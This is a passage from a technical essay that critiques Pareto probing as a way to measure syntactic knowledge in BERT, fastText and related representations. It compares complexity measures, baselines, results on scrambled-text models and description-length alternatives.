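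| Arc labeling, nuclear norm | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| Arc labeling, rank | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.65 |
| Arc labeling, label-shuffled | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.60 |

On part-of-speech labeling, BERT is ahead in eight of the fifteen comparisons, behind in six and tied in one. Eight of the differences are 0.02 or less, so they could be noise. On arc labeling, BERT is ahead in thirteen comparisons and never behind.

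### The dictionary baseline

To show how easy the tasks are, Pimentel and colleagues also tried a method that uses no representations. It gives each word its most common label in the training data. A word that isn't in the training data gets the most common label overall.

In "I will book a room and bring a book," this dictionary would probably label eight of the nine words correctly. It would miss only the first "book," assuming "book" is usually a noun in the training data. A perfect contextual representation could therefore add only one correct label.

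For arc labeling, the dictionary looks up the pair of linked words and returns the most common relation between them. If the pair is new, it falls back on the most common relation of the dependent word, then on that of the head word, and finally on the most common relation overall. Its test accuracies were:

| Task | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech labeling | 86% | 86% | 87% | 72% | 83% |
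| Arc labeling | 67% | 68% | 63% | 62% | 58% |

The dictionary's part-of-speech accuracy for English is 86 percent, so a better representation can beat it by at most 14 percentage points, and not all of those points depend on context. The dictionary mislabels ambiguous words such as "book" and has to guess on words missing from the training data. Only context can fix the errors on ambiguous words. But fastText can help with the missing words, because it was trained on far more text than a treebank contains and builds each word's vector partly from its spelling. A new word ending in "-ly" gets a vector close to those of other adverbs, so a probe can label it without using the rest of the sentence.

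A second problem is that simple probes already do nearly as well as complex ones. Among MLPs, probes that could memorize little were as accurate as those that could memorize a lot, which Pimentel and colleagues call the most striking feature of their MLP curves. Linear probes were almost as good as MLPs. The frontier therefore rises steeply at the left edge of the plot, then stays nearly flat.

On such a frontier, the hypervolume says little that accuracy doesn't. If the best probe has accuracy $a$, and a probe of complexity $c_0$ already reaches it, then

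$$\mathrm{PH} \approx a\left(1 - \frac{c_0}{C}\right)$$

When complexity is measured by label-shuffled accuracy, $C = 1$. Even a probe that memorizes nothing can guess the most common label, so $c_0$ can't be much lower than that label's share of the words. If this share is 17 percent and the best probe is right 96 percent of the time, the highest possible hypervolume is about $0.96 \times 0.83 = 0.80$. The three contextual models scored 0.78 to 0.80 on English parts of speech, so they probably had almost no room to differ. Pareto probing was meant to show how much complexity a probe needs to reach a given accuracy, but on this task a probe needs very little with every serious representation.

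### Where arc labeling does separate them

Arc labeling does partly separate the representations in English, so the claim that both tasks fail needs a qualification. BERT beats fastText by 0.13 under the nuclear norm, 0.15 under rank and 0.11 under label shuffling. Under the nuclear norm, fastText scores 0.74, BERT 0.87 and ALBERT 0.89, so BERT halves fastText's distance from a perfect score. On full dependency parsing, which Pimentel and colleagues recommend instead, BERT's lead in English is 0.17 under label shuffling.

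The paper describes BERT's improvements on arc labeling as relatively small across languages. This is accurate for the four languages other than English, where BERT's lead with the nuclear norm is between zero and 0.04. But a lack of room for improvement doesn't easily explain these small gains. The dictionary leaves 32 points of room in English and between 33 and 42 in the other languages, so if room were all that mattered, English should show the smallest gap between BERT and fastText, but it shows the largest.

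Word endings are a likely reason. In English, "room" has the same form whether it is a subject or an object, so a probe can't determine which one it is from its fastText vector. In Finnish, "room" is "huone" as a subject but "huoneen" in the sentence "I book a room". FastText gives the two forms different vectors, so a probe can learn that the second is often an object. Basque, Turkish and Marathi also mark grammatical roles with endings or similar markers. In these languages, the word alone provides some of the information that English expresses through word order.

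The other baselines fit this explanation. One-hot vectors identify each word but don't encode its spelling, so fastText should have a larger advantage over them in languages with informative endings. On arc labeling, with rank as the measure, fastText's lead is only 0.01 in English, but 0.06 in Basque, 0.09 in Marathi, 0.12 in Turkish and 0.13 in Finnish. Some of this advantage must come from words missing from the treebank, which are more common in languages where each noun has many forms.

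Multilingual BERT may also be worse at these languages. It divides its capacity and its vocabulary of word pieces among about a hundred languages, and English had much more training text than Basque or Marathi. The experiments can't distinguish a weak model from an easy task, because they include no contextual model trained only on Finnish or Turkish. If a Finnish BERT beat fastText by a wide margin on the same arcs, that would show that the task was not the main problem.

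### How the ranking depends on the measure

Pimentel and colleagues draw their most surprising conclusion from part-of-speech labeling with the nuclear norm, where fastText scores higher than BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. They put most of the rank results in an appendix and remark that these "showed a similar trend". The remark is fair for arc labeling, where BERT does at least as well as fastText under both measures. It isn't fair for part-of-speech labeling, where measuring complexity by rank reverses the result. BERT then scores higher in four of the five languages, and fastText scores higher only in Turkish, by 0.01. Under label shuffling, fastText scores higher in Marathi and Turkish and ties with BERT in Finnish.

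Turkish is therefore the only language in which fastText does better than BERT under all three measures. In Basque and Finnish, the abstract's question of why fastText should encode more "morpho-syntactic information" than BERT arises only with the nuclear norm.

The paper also states that fastText and one-hot vectors "Pareto-dominate" BERT on part-of-speech labeling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, meaning that they are more accurate at any complexity. This can't be true of one-hot vectors alone, because their hypervolume would then be at least as high as BERT's. It is lower in all three languages, at 0.84 against 0.85 in Basque, 0.84 against 0.86 in Finnish and 0.81 against 0.84 in Turkish. The statement makes sense if it refers to the two baselines together, with one-hot vectors beating BERT for the simplest probes and fastText beating it for the rest.

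BERT does better under rank than under the nuclear norm, possibly because the nuclear norm, unlike rank, depends on how large the probe's weights have to be. BERT may encode parts of speech in as few directions as fastText does, but with smaller differences along them, so a probe needs larger weights to use them. RoBERTa shows the same pattern more clearly. On English arc labeling, it ties with BERT at 0.85 under rank but falls 0.08 behind under the nuclear norm. The two models need about the same number of directions, but RoBERTa's vectors seem to require larger weights.

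Weight size, measured here by the nuclear norm, is a questionable measure of complexity when the other axis is accuracy. A linear probe predicts the label with the highest score. If we multiply its matrix and constants by 0.01, all the scores shrink in proportion, so the same label still has the highest score. The nuclear norm falls to a hundredth of what it was, but the accuracy doesn't change. So whatever accuracy a linear probe can reach, another linear probe can reach with a norm close to zero.

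The published curves rise with the norm only because training minimizes cross-entropy, which favors confident predictions and therefore large weights. Under a strong penalty, the probe loses the distinctions that reduce cross-entropy least relative to the norm they require. The frontier therefore describes the probes that this training produces, rather than the best accuracy possible at each norm. Rank doesn't have this problem, because multiplying a matrix by 0.01 leaves its rank unchanged.

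The cap of 400 on the norm matters too. When Pimentel and colleagues plot the frontiers without the cap, the norms extend to at least 5,000 for English arc labeling, so the score for that task covers less than a tenth of the plotted range.

The strangest result under label shuffling is in Marathi, where BERT scores 0.50 on part-of-speech labeling, below fastText (0.57) and even random vectors (0.52). This is probably because the measure counts the same MLP as more complex on BERT, whose vectors make shuffled labels easier to memorize, and not because random vectors encode Marathi grammar better. Under the nuclear norm, BERT scores 0.80 and random vectors score 0.62.

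*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) offers a possible reason why fastText suits simple probes. It uses a probe to find the individual numbers in a vector that encode a grammatical attribute. Across 36 languages, a few numbers were enough for most attributes, and fastText concentrated its linguistic structure more than BERT did. This concentration can't explain the hypervolumes by itself. If we rotate all the vectors so that a property stored in one number is spread over all of them, a linear probe can rotate its matrix to match without changing its rank or nuclear norm. Concentration would help under the nuclear norm only if it also meant larger differences between the words that the probe has to separate.

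### The problem with the one-hot baseline

Pimentel and colleagues call the results for one-hot vectors "quite stunning", because a very simple linear probe does better on them than on BERT. In their one-hot baseline, each word in the training data starts with a vector of random numbers rather than a list of zeros with a single 1, and training adjusts these vectors along with the probe. The random baseline starts with the same kind of vectors but keeps them fixed.

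Let $e_w$ be the true one-hot vector of word $w$, and let $E$ be the table of trained vectors, with one column per word. The scores for the word are

$$W E\, e_w$$

so the complete probe on the one-hot vector is the product $WE$. The complexity measures for linear probes cover only $W$. With 20,000 distinct words and 300 numbers per word, $E$ would contain six million trained weights that add nothing to the measured complexity, whereas $W$ would have 5,100 for 17 labels.

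The effect on rank is easy to work out. Suppose $W$ has rank 2, so that the probe sees each word as a point in a plane:

1. Assign each of the 17 labels a direction in the plane, evenly spaced like the marks on a clock.
2. Let the score for a label be the component of the word's point in that label's direction.
3. During training, move each word's point so that it lies in the direction of the word's most common label. That label then has the highest score.

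A rank-2 probe can therefore reproduce the whole dictionary for the words in the training data, however large the vocabulary is. A probe on frozen vectors can only learn which plane to project the words onto, because it can't move each word separately.

The English score is close to what this predicts. Suppose one-hot probes match the dictionary's 86 percent from rank 2 upward, and suppose we give them no credit below that. On an axis of 17 ranks, the hypervolume would be

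$$\frac{15}{17} \times 0.86 \approx 0.76$$

The published figure is 0.76. The exact match is partly luck, because a rank-1 probe also gets some words right and real training is imperfect. But the frontier must be near the dictionary's accuracy for most ranks.

The nuclear norm misses even more of the complexity. Suppose the 20,000 words divide evenly among the 17 labels, and the probe gives each word a score of 5 for its own label and 0 for the others. A single matrix applied directly to the true one-hot vectors would have 17 singular values of about 171 each, for a nuclear norm of about 2,900, far above the cap of 400. If training instead gives all the words with the same label one shared vector of length 1, perpendicular to the vectors for other labels, $W$ produces identical scores with 17 singular values of 5 and a norm of 85, well below the cap. Dividing each vector by its length, as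 the original code may have done, doesn't prevent this, because training can still change the vectors' directions.

The random baseline shows how much the trained vectors may contribute. One-hot and random vectors both identify the word and contain nothing else, so apart from training they should give similar results. These are their hypervolumes on part-of-speech labeling, with one-hot first and random second:

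| Complexity measure | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.84 / 0.58 | 0.85 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.57 | 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.58 |
| Rank | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.73 / 0.51 | 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.70 / 0.52 |
| Label-shuffled | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.45 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.59 |

With the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors have a hypervolume within 0.03 of the dictionary's accuracy in every language. Because the hypervolume averages accuracy over the whole range of complexity, this is almost the score they would get if they matched the dictionary's accuracy at zero complexity. Random vectors score far lower except in Marathi, where the treebank is so small that a linear probe can learn many of its words one by one from frozen vectors.

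The one-hot vectors' lead disappears when complexity is measured by label shuffling. If the word vectors train along with the probe on the shuffled labels, their capacity to memorize counts as complexity, so we would expect the lead to disappear if it came from uncounted capacity. But this comparison also uses MLPs instead of linear probes, and an MLP can learn more from random vectors than a linear probe can, so the change of measure may not be the only cause.

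The available code supports part of this account. Probe-Ably's adapted version of the linear probe computes the nuclear norm from a single linear layer, which confirms that the norm covers only that layer. The adapted version contains no table of trained word vectors, so it doesn't show how the original experiments handled one-hot vectors. The evidence for that is the article itself, which states that the one-hot vectors are learned and defines both rank and nuclear norm on $W$ alone.

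None of this affects the comparison between BERT and fastText, since both sets of vectors are frozen. But it weakens the argument that anyone who prefers simple probes must conclude that one-hot vectors encode more grammar than BERT, because those probes are simple only if we ignore most of their trained weights. The random vectors are not a fair substitute, because a linear probe can't extract a full dictionary from them when the vocabulary is large. A cleaner test would apply $W$ directly to true one-hot vectors, so that every trained weight counts toward the probe's complexity. We could then compare the complexity needed to learn the dictionary with the complexity needed to decode BERT's vectors.

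## Does full dependency parsing separate representations better?

In Basque, English and Finnish, BERT's lead over fastText is clearly wider on full dependency parsing than on the labeling tasks. In Turkish the lead is barely wider, and in Marathi BERT falls slightly behind. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the task because finding the word that each word attaches to requires information about the rest of the sentence. BERT's lead may not measure knowledge of grammar, however, since models trained on scrambled sentences score nearly as high as a model trained on ordinary text.

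### The parsing probe

The probe is a cut-down version of a parser that Timothy Dozat and Christopher Manning published in 2017. Their parser runs an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, over the whole sentence before it compares any words, so it can work out each word's context for itself. Pimentel and colleagues removed the LSTM, so that information about context has to come from the representations. Their version works in four steps:

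1. An MLP converts each word's vector $h_i$ into a vector $a_i$, which describes the word as a possible head (a word that others attach to).
2. A second MLP of the same design, with its own weights, converts each word's vector $h_j$ into a vector $b_j$, which describes the word as a dependent.
3. A trained matrix $W$ combines these into a score for every pair of words, $s_{ij} = a_i^\top W b_j$.
4. For each dependent $j$, a softmax turns the scores of all candidate heads into probabilities:

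$$p(\text{head of } j \text{ is } i) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{kj}}}$$

Pimentel and colleagues call the score biaffine, after the original parser, but the formula they print is bilinear because it has only the product term. They measure accuracy by the unlabeled attachment score, the share of words whose head the probe finds, regardless of the relation's label.

In "I will book a room and bring a book," fastText gives both occurrences of "a" the same vector, so this probe must give both the same head, although the first belongs to "room" and the second to the noun "book". The two occurrences of "book" also get identical scores as heads, so the probe has no basis for picking the first one as the head of "I", "will", "room" and "bring". BERT gives every occurrence its own vector, so a probe on BERT has neither problem.

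To measure complexity by label-shuffled accuracy, Pimentel and colleagues permute the heads within each sentence. The words "and" and "room", for example, might swap heads. The resulting links no longer form a tree, and the idea is that a probe can only memorize them.

But permuting the heads doesn't change how many words attach to each head. The first "book" is still the head of four of the nine words, so a probe that always picks the main verb gets 44 percent of this sentence right without memorizing anything. Main verbs are probably easier to find from BERT's vectors than from fastText's. If so, the measure makes probes on BERT look more complex than they are, and BERT's true lead is larger than the published one.

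### Results in five languages

These are the hypervolumes for parsing, with label-shuffled accuracy as the complexity measure:

| Language | BERT | fastText | Random | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

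In English, fastText is only 0.01 ahead of random vectors, so what it encodes beyond word identity adds almost nothing. In Finnish, where word endings mark grammatical roles, fastText is 0.10 ahead.

Subtracting fastText's score from BERT's gives the gap for each language, which we can compare with the gaps on the two simpler tasks under the same complexity measure:

| Task | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
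|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech labeling | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Arc labeling | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Parsing | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

The gap grows most for Finnish, from 0.02 on arc labeling to 0.13 on parsing. Case endings reveal much of the answer in arc labeling because they can show that a noun is an object, but they don't show which of two verbs it belongs to, which parsing requires.

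Parsing does less to separate the contextual models from each other. In English, ALBERT ties with BERT at 0.57, and RoBERTa scores 0.54.

The frontiers are also more useful for parsing than for part-of-speech labeling, where they were nearly flat. On parsing, accuracy keeps rising as probes get more complex, and linear probes do worse than MLPs. When Pimentel and colleagues measure complexity by the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors again do best with the very simplest probes.

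The Marathi result probably has more to do with the treebank than with BERT. Universal Dependencies' *UD Marathi UFAL* lists only 466 sentences and 3,847 words, including the test set. A probe that has to learn two MLPs and a matrix from so little data will struggle on any representation. It can also easily memorize permuted heads, as it can shuffled labels.

The test data are small too. If they make up a tenth of the treebank, they contain about 385 words, and an accuracy near 60 percent has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A difference of 0.02 between two hypervolumes is then too small to interpret. One could test the effect of size by training the English probes on 400 sentences and seeing whether BERT's lead disappears in English too. But size can't explain everything, because the Turkish treebank is much larger than the Marathi one and the gap in Turkish is still only 0.04.

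### Position and meaning

BERT's input includes a vector for the position of each word piece, so its representations can show where a word stands in the sentence. FastText vectors contain no positions, and Pimentel and colleagues didn't test a version with positions added. This difference has little to do with grammar, but with position information alone, a probe could learn from the treebank that "a" usually attaches to a noun one or two words to its right.

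In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) included such a baseline by appending BERT's position vectors to fastText vectors. (Ryan Cotterell also co-wrote *Pareto Probing*.) They mainly asked whether probes rely on meaning. In "I will book a room," a probe could link "room" to "book" because people book rooms, without using the sentence's structure.

They trained probes on ordinary English sentences. For the test, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had the same grammatical form, in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which left the correct trees unchanged. With a probe trained to recover whole trees, the scores of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, so the probe relied partly on meaning. Even on the invented words, BERT scored 20.4 points higher than fastText with positions.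 This is good evidence that BERT's vectors contain something useful for parsing beyond position and ordinary word meaning.

Much less of the lead remained with a second probe, which was trained to predict the distance between words in the tree. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words fell from 0.078 to 0.037 in correlation. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a method that just links each word to its neighbor. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the weakness may lie in the probes, which had only seen ordinary words.

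They also point out that these scores cover little of a grammatical analysis. A five-word sentence has 125 possible trees if direction and labels don't count. It has 625 if direction counts, as in the parsing probe of Pimentel and colleagues, and just over a billion if the probe must also name each relation.

### Models trained on scrambled text

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) applied Pareto probing to models that had never seen normal word order. Their team was only partly independent of the one that introduced Pareto probing, because Adina Williams co-wrote both papers and Sinha and colleagues thank Tiago Pimentel for help.

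They trained RoBERTa models from scratch on books and Wikipedia, with the text altered in one of these ways:

- **Single words shuffled.** Each sentence keeps its words, but no word stays in its original position. The example sentence might become "a bring room I book will and book a."
- **Groups of two, three or four words shuffled.** Neighboring words stay together in randomly chosen groups, and the groups change places. With groups of two, the result might be "room I will a book book a and bring."
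- **Words drawn from the whole corpus.** Each word is a random draw according to its frequency, so the text doesn't even preserve which words occur in the same sentence. Only names of people, places and the like stay whole.

Scrambling affected only this training. For the probing experiments, every model read normal sentences, and the probes trained on correct trees. Sinha and colleagues used the English Web Treebank, as Pimentel and colleagues had, and the larger Penn Treebank. The table gives averages over three models of each kind, with the attachment score of the best MLP probe in percent:

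| Training text | Web Treebank: hypervolume | Web Treebank: score | Penn Treebank: hypervolume | Penn Treebank: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 0.528 | 80.4 | 0.682 | 87.0 |
| Groups of four shuffled | 0.525 | 78.0 | 0.683 | 85.6 |
| Groups of three shuffled | 0.528 | 77.8 | 0.689 | 85.9 |
| Groups of two shuffled | 0.529 | 78.2 | 0.681 | 84.7 |
| Single words shuffled | 0.489 | 69.3 | 0.648 | 79.4 |
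| Drawn from whole corpus | 0.510 | 74.2 | 0.640 | 80.1 |

Training on shuffled pairs of words gives as good a hypervolume as training on English. Shuffling single words lowers it by 0.039 on the Web Treebank, where the three models trained this way varied a lot (standard deviation 0.03). The drop on the Penn Treebank is similar but clearer relative to the noise, at about four standard errors. Accuracy separates the models better than hypervolume does. On the Web Treebank, the best probe's accuracy is about two points lower with shuffled pairs and eleven points lower with shuffled words.

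The last row has the strangest result. A model trained on text in which words appear together only by chance scores 0.510, while fastText scored 0.40 on the same treebank in the original experiments. The two papers' scales seem comparable, since RoBERTa scored 0.54 in one and 0.528 in the other. If they are, a model can close most of the gap between fastText and a normally trained model without training on any sentences. Word position is the obvious candidate explanation, but confirming it would require testing a version of fastText with positions.

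The results on the two treebanks also support the explanation for Marathi. The normally trained model scores 0.15 higher on the Penn Treebank, which has 39,832 training sentences compared with 12,543 in the Web Treebank. The texts differ in other ways, but we would expect a higher score on the larger treebank if more data makes memorization harder. The entire Marathi treebank is less than 4 percent the size of the Web Treebank's training set.

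### Did the scrambled models learn syntax anyway?

These results may mean that a model can work out grammar even from scrambled sentences. The words in a sentence do limit their possible order a good deal. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a pretrained language model to find the most likely order for a bag of words. Replacing the true order with the inferred one caused little or no loss on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. But this shows only that a model trained on normal English text can usually put scrambled words back in order. The experiment didn't test whether a model can learn English from scrambled text.

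Sinha and colleagues had used the same random seed to shuffle every sentence, so the shuffling might have followed a pattern that a model could learn to undo. To check this, they trained another model on text shuffled with varying seeds. After further training on language tasks, its results on most of them were hardly different.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found a subtler leak. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces, so the pieces of a long word stayed next to each other in the right order. A model can learn from these pieces that neighboring positions belong together. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

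Ravishankar and colleagues tested whether the final vectors preserve word order by training a linear classifier to predict which of two words comes first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80 percent of the time on the normally trained model, 72 percent on the model trained on shuffled words, and 50 percent, which is chance, on a model without position vectors. So the final vectors of the model trained on shuffled words still encode the order of the input sentence, and a probe can combine that order with what it learns from the treebank, even if the model hasn't learned any grammar.

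Ravishankar and colleagues then broke down parsing accuracy by the distance between the linked words. They used a simpler bilinear probe instead of the one from Pareto probing, which they describe as "acting more like a parser". The model trained on shuffled words came closest to the normal one on links between adjacent words and did worse on longer links. Many links in English are short, so a model can get a good overall score with mostly local information.

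Distance matters for normally trained models as well. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured how often a linear tree probe recovers each of 42 grammatical relations from BERT. The average distance between the two words, the spread of that distance, and how varied the heads are in meaning together explained 74 percent of the variation in recovery. They estimate that doubling the typical distance lowers recovery by about 17 percentage points if the other two properties stay the same. They found similar patterns in four other models, but none of the results carried over to the model that Sinha and colleagues had trained on shuffled words. Models can therefore have similar overall scores but quite different successes and failures.

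Tests without a trained probe also suggest that the scrambled models lack something. Sinha and colleagues hid the verb in a sentence and compared the probabilities that each model gave to its singular and plural forms. On Wikipedia sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, the normal model gave the right form the higher probability 91 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the model trained on shuffled words and 67 percent for the one trained on shuffled groups of four. A second set of sentences gave a similar result, while a third, with very noisy scores, showed no clear difference. The test is a little unfair to the scrambled models, because they were not trained on normal sentences and gave both forms very low probabilities. Still, the normal model and the one trained on shuffled groups of four differ by 24 points on the Wikipedia sentences and by only 0.003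 in parsing hypervolume, which is hard to reconcile with both having learned the same grammar.

I find the second reading more convincing because the parsing probe benefits from information about position, local context and word meaning as well as syntax, and it can learn enough from the treebank to make up for much of what a model lacks.

Sinha and colleagues also tried a more powerful parser, a full modern one with its own LSTMs, and it made up for the differences between the models. On the Web Treebank, every model scored between 90.5 and 91.2 percent, and the model trained on shuffled words scored highest. Pimentel and colleagues therefore had good reason to remove the LSTM, but their MLPs can still learn a lot by themselves. As *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) observes, a powerful syntactic probe looks much like a traditional parser.

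### Is the case for parsing circular?

Pimentel and colleagues reject the labeling tasks partly because BERT doesn't clearly beat fastText on them, and recommend parsing partly because BERT clearly wins there. They then conclude from the parsing results that contextual representations encode much more about syntax, "as expected". But if a task counts as good only when BERT wins, BERT's win isn't evidence that it encodes more syntax. If fastText had won at parsing too, by the same reasoning they would have needed an even harder task.

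The expectation itself rests on the success of models like BERT at demanding tasks such as question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The scrambled models weaken that support. After further training on GLUE and a paraphrase test, the model trained on shuffled words was on average only 3.3 points less accurate than the normal one, so high scores on such tasks don't require much knowledge of word order from pretraining. (Ravishankar and colleagues found a larger average gap, 8.1 points, on tasks that depend more on context, such as working out what a pronoun refers to.)

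The best reply to the objection is that there are reasons to choose parsing over part-of-speech labeling that don't depend on BERT's reputation. Parsing needs context because the correct answer for a word is another word in the same sentence. The two occurrences of "a" in the example have different answers, so no method that looks at each word type in isolation can get both right. Part-of-speech labeling is a weaker test because a dictionary with no representations labels 86 percent of English words correctly.

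This reply justifies the choice of task, but it doesn't establish what a high score means. If fastText must do badly because it can't tell two occurrences of a word apart, any representation that can has an advantage, whether or not it encodes syntax. BERT's lead of 0.17 in English shows that its vectors carry usable information about context. Measuring how much of that information is syntactic requires comparing BERT with baselines that also have context, such as fastText with positions or a contextual model with random weights.

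Comparing models with controlled training avoids this circularity, because we expect them to differ based on their training text, not on anyone's opinion of the models. Sinha and colleagues' experiment provides such a test. A measure of syntactic knowledge should score a model trained on English higher than one trained on shuffled pairs of words, but the parsing hypervolume is the same for both.

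## Can a single score replace the curve?

Pareto probing lets the researcher choose how to trade accuracy against complexity. Three alternatives are description length, surplus description length and Bayesian evidence. They fix the trade-off in advance and give each representation a single score, but each depends on some other choice that can change which representation ranks first.

### The cost of sending the labels

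*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Without a probe, a label with $K$ possible values takes $\log_2 K$ bits, or about 5.5 bits for the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank. With a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, the label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit if $p$ is one half and about 0.014 bits if $p$ is 0.99. The total over all words is the probe's cross-entropy, so better predictions make the message shorter.

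But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must convey that too. The score therefore depends on the probe's complexity, and Voita and Titov compute this score in two ways.

The variational code sends the weights. Sender and receiver first agree on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over weights. Training then finds a second distribution $\beta$, which describes how precisely each weight has to be set, and the description length is

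$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(t_i \mid h_i)$$

The first term measures the probe's complexity by how far $\beta$ departs from the prior. A weight that can vary widely without hurting the predictions can stay close to the prior, so it adds almost nothing to this term. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favors deleting whole neurons, so training also prunes the probe. A probe on ELMo's first layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. It kept 55 and 35 units in its two layers when trained on real parts of speech, but 272 and 260 when trained on the random labels of Hewitt and Liang's control task.

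The online code never sends the weights. Sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure, and then proceed in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels at $\log_2 K$ bits each.
2. Both sides train the same probe on these labels, so they end up with identical probes.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block, and the receiver uses it to decode the block.
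4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels are left.

Suppose there are 800 words, four possible labels and two made-up representations, C and D:

| Words sent | Probe trained on | C: bits per word | C: total | D: bits per word | D: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | first 200 | 0.6 | 120 | 1.4 | 280 |
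| 401–800 | first 400 | 0.4 | 160 | 0.8 | 320 |
| All | | | **580** | | **980** |

Suppose also that after training on all 800 words, both probes need 0.3 bits per word. Someone who already had the final probe could send the labels in 240 bits with either representation. Voita and Titov interpret the remainder as the number of bits needed to describe the probe, which is 340 for C and 740 for D. The final probes are equally good, but the one on C needed fewer examples to reach that quality.

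### Real labels and random labels

Voita and Titov applied both codes to the part-of-speech data of Hewitt and Liang. In each cell, the real task comes first and the control task second, with code lengths in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
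| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, yet the random labels take at least 1.6 times as many bits to encode. With hidden layers of 50 units, the accuracies are almost equal, at 93.7 and 93.1 percent, but the online code is 2.5 times as long for the random labels.

This contrast is less impressive because the control task's longer code partly reflects how the task was built. Random labels take many bits to send whatever the representation. If a text has 40,000 distinct words and each random tag carries 4 bits, no code can average fewer than 160,000 bits for the control task. Real parts of speech have no such minimum because they follow rules, such as that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs.

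Comparisons between layers on the same task don't have this problem. ELMo's first two layers differ in accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and their order sometimes reversed across five random seeds, but their code lengths for the real task remained clearly different. The three layers' order by code length was also the same for all ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units.

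"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" describes code lengths as stable across probe designs, which is true for the real task but not for the control task, where the labels are random. On ELMo's first layer, the online code ranged from 87,000 to 96,000 bits for real labels and from 477,000 to 790,000 for random ones. The paper also reports that the online and variational codes agree, but its results include an exception. For coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, it compares ELMo's second layer with a version that had random weights above the word vectors. The variational code was longer for the trained layer (56,800 bits against 54,300), while the online code was shorter (55,000 against 65,000), so a researcher who used only the variational code would rank the untrained network higher.

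### Description length as one point on the curve

Description length has a simple relation to the Pareto frontier. If a probe takes $c$ bits to send and leaves an average of $\ell$ bits per word, the total for $n$ words is

$$c + n\,\ell$$

On a plot with $c$ on the horizontal axis and $\ell$ on the vertical axis, probes with the same total description length lie on a straight line with slope $-1/n$. The probe with the shortest description is at the point where the lowest such line touches the frontier. Minimizing description length therefore selects one point on the curve, and which point it selects depends on $n$, the number of labeled words.

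Suppose the best probe on one representation takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.5 bits per word, while the best probe on another takes 10,000 bits and leaves 0.2 bits per word. With 10,000 words, the totals are 6,000 and 12,000 bits, so the first representation scores better. With 100,000 words, the totals are 51,000 and 30,000 bits, so the second scores better. The order switches at 30,000 words, even though the representations and probes stay the same.

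This can't happen if one frontier dominates the other. A probe that is no more complex than another and leaves no more uncertainty has an equal or shorter total for every $n$. The single score and the curve can lead to different conclusions only when the frontiers cross, which is also when the hypervolume depends on its bound.

Description length is the better measure in one respect. Shrinking a linear probe's matrix lowers its nuclear norm without changing its accuracy, but it makes the probe's probabilities almost uniform. The labels then take far more bits to send, and description length includes those bits.

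### Why the size of the dataset matters

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) made this dependence on dataset size their main objection. They plot a probe's loss on new data against the number of labeled examples it trained on. Accuracy at a fixed dataset size corresponds to the curve's height at one point, and an estimate of mutual information corresponds to its height at the far right. The online description length is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset.

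If two curves cross, both the height and the area can favor different representations at different sizes. This happened with ELMo. Whitney and colleagues used the part-of-speech task and code of Voita and Titov, and these are their description lengths in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits:

| Labeled words | Word vectors | First layer | Second layer |
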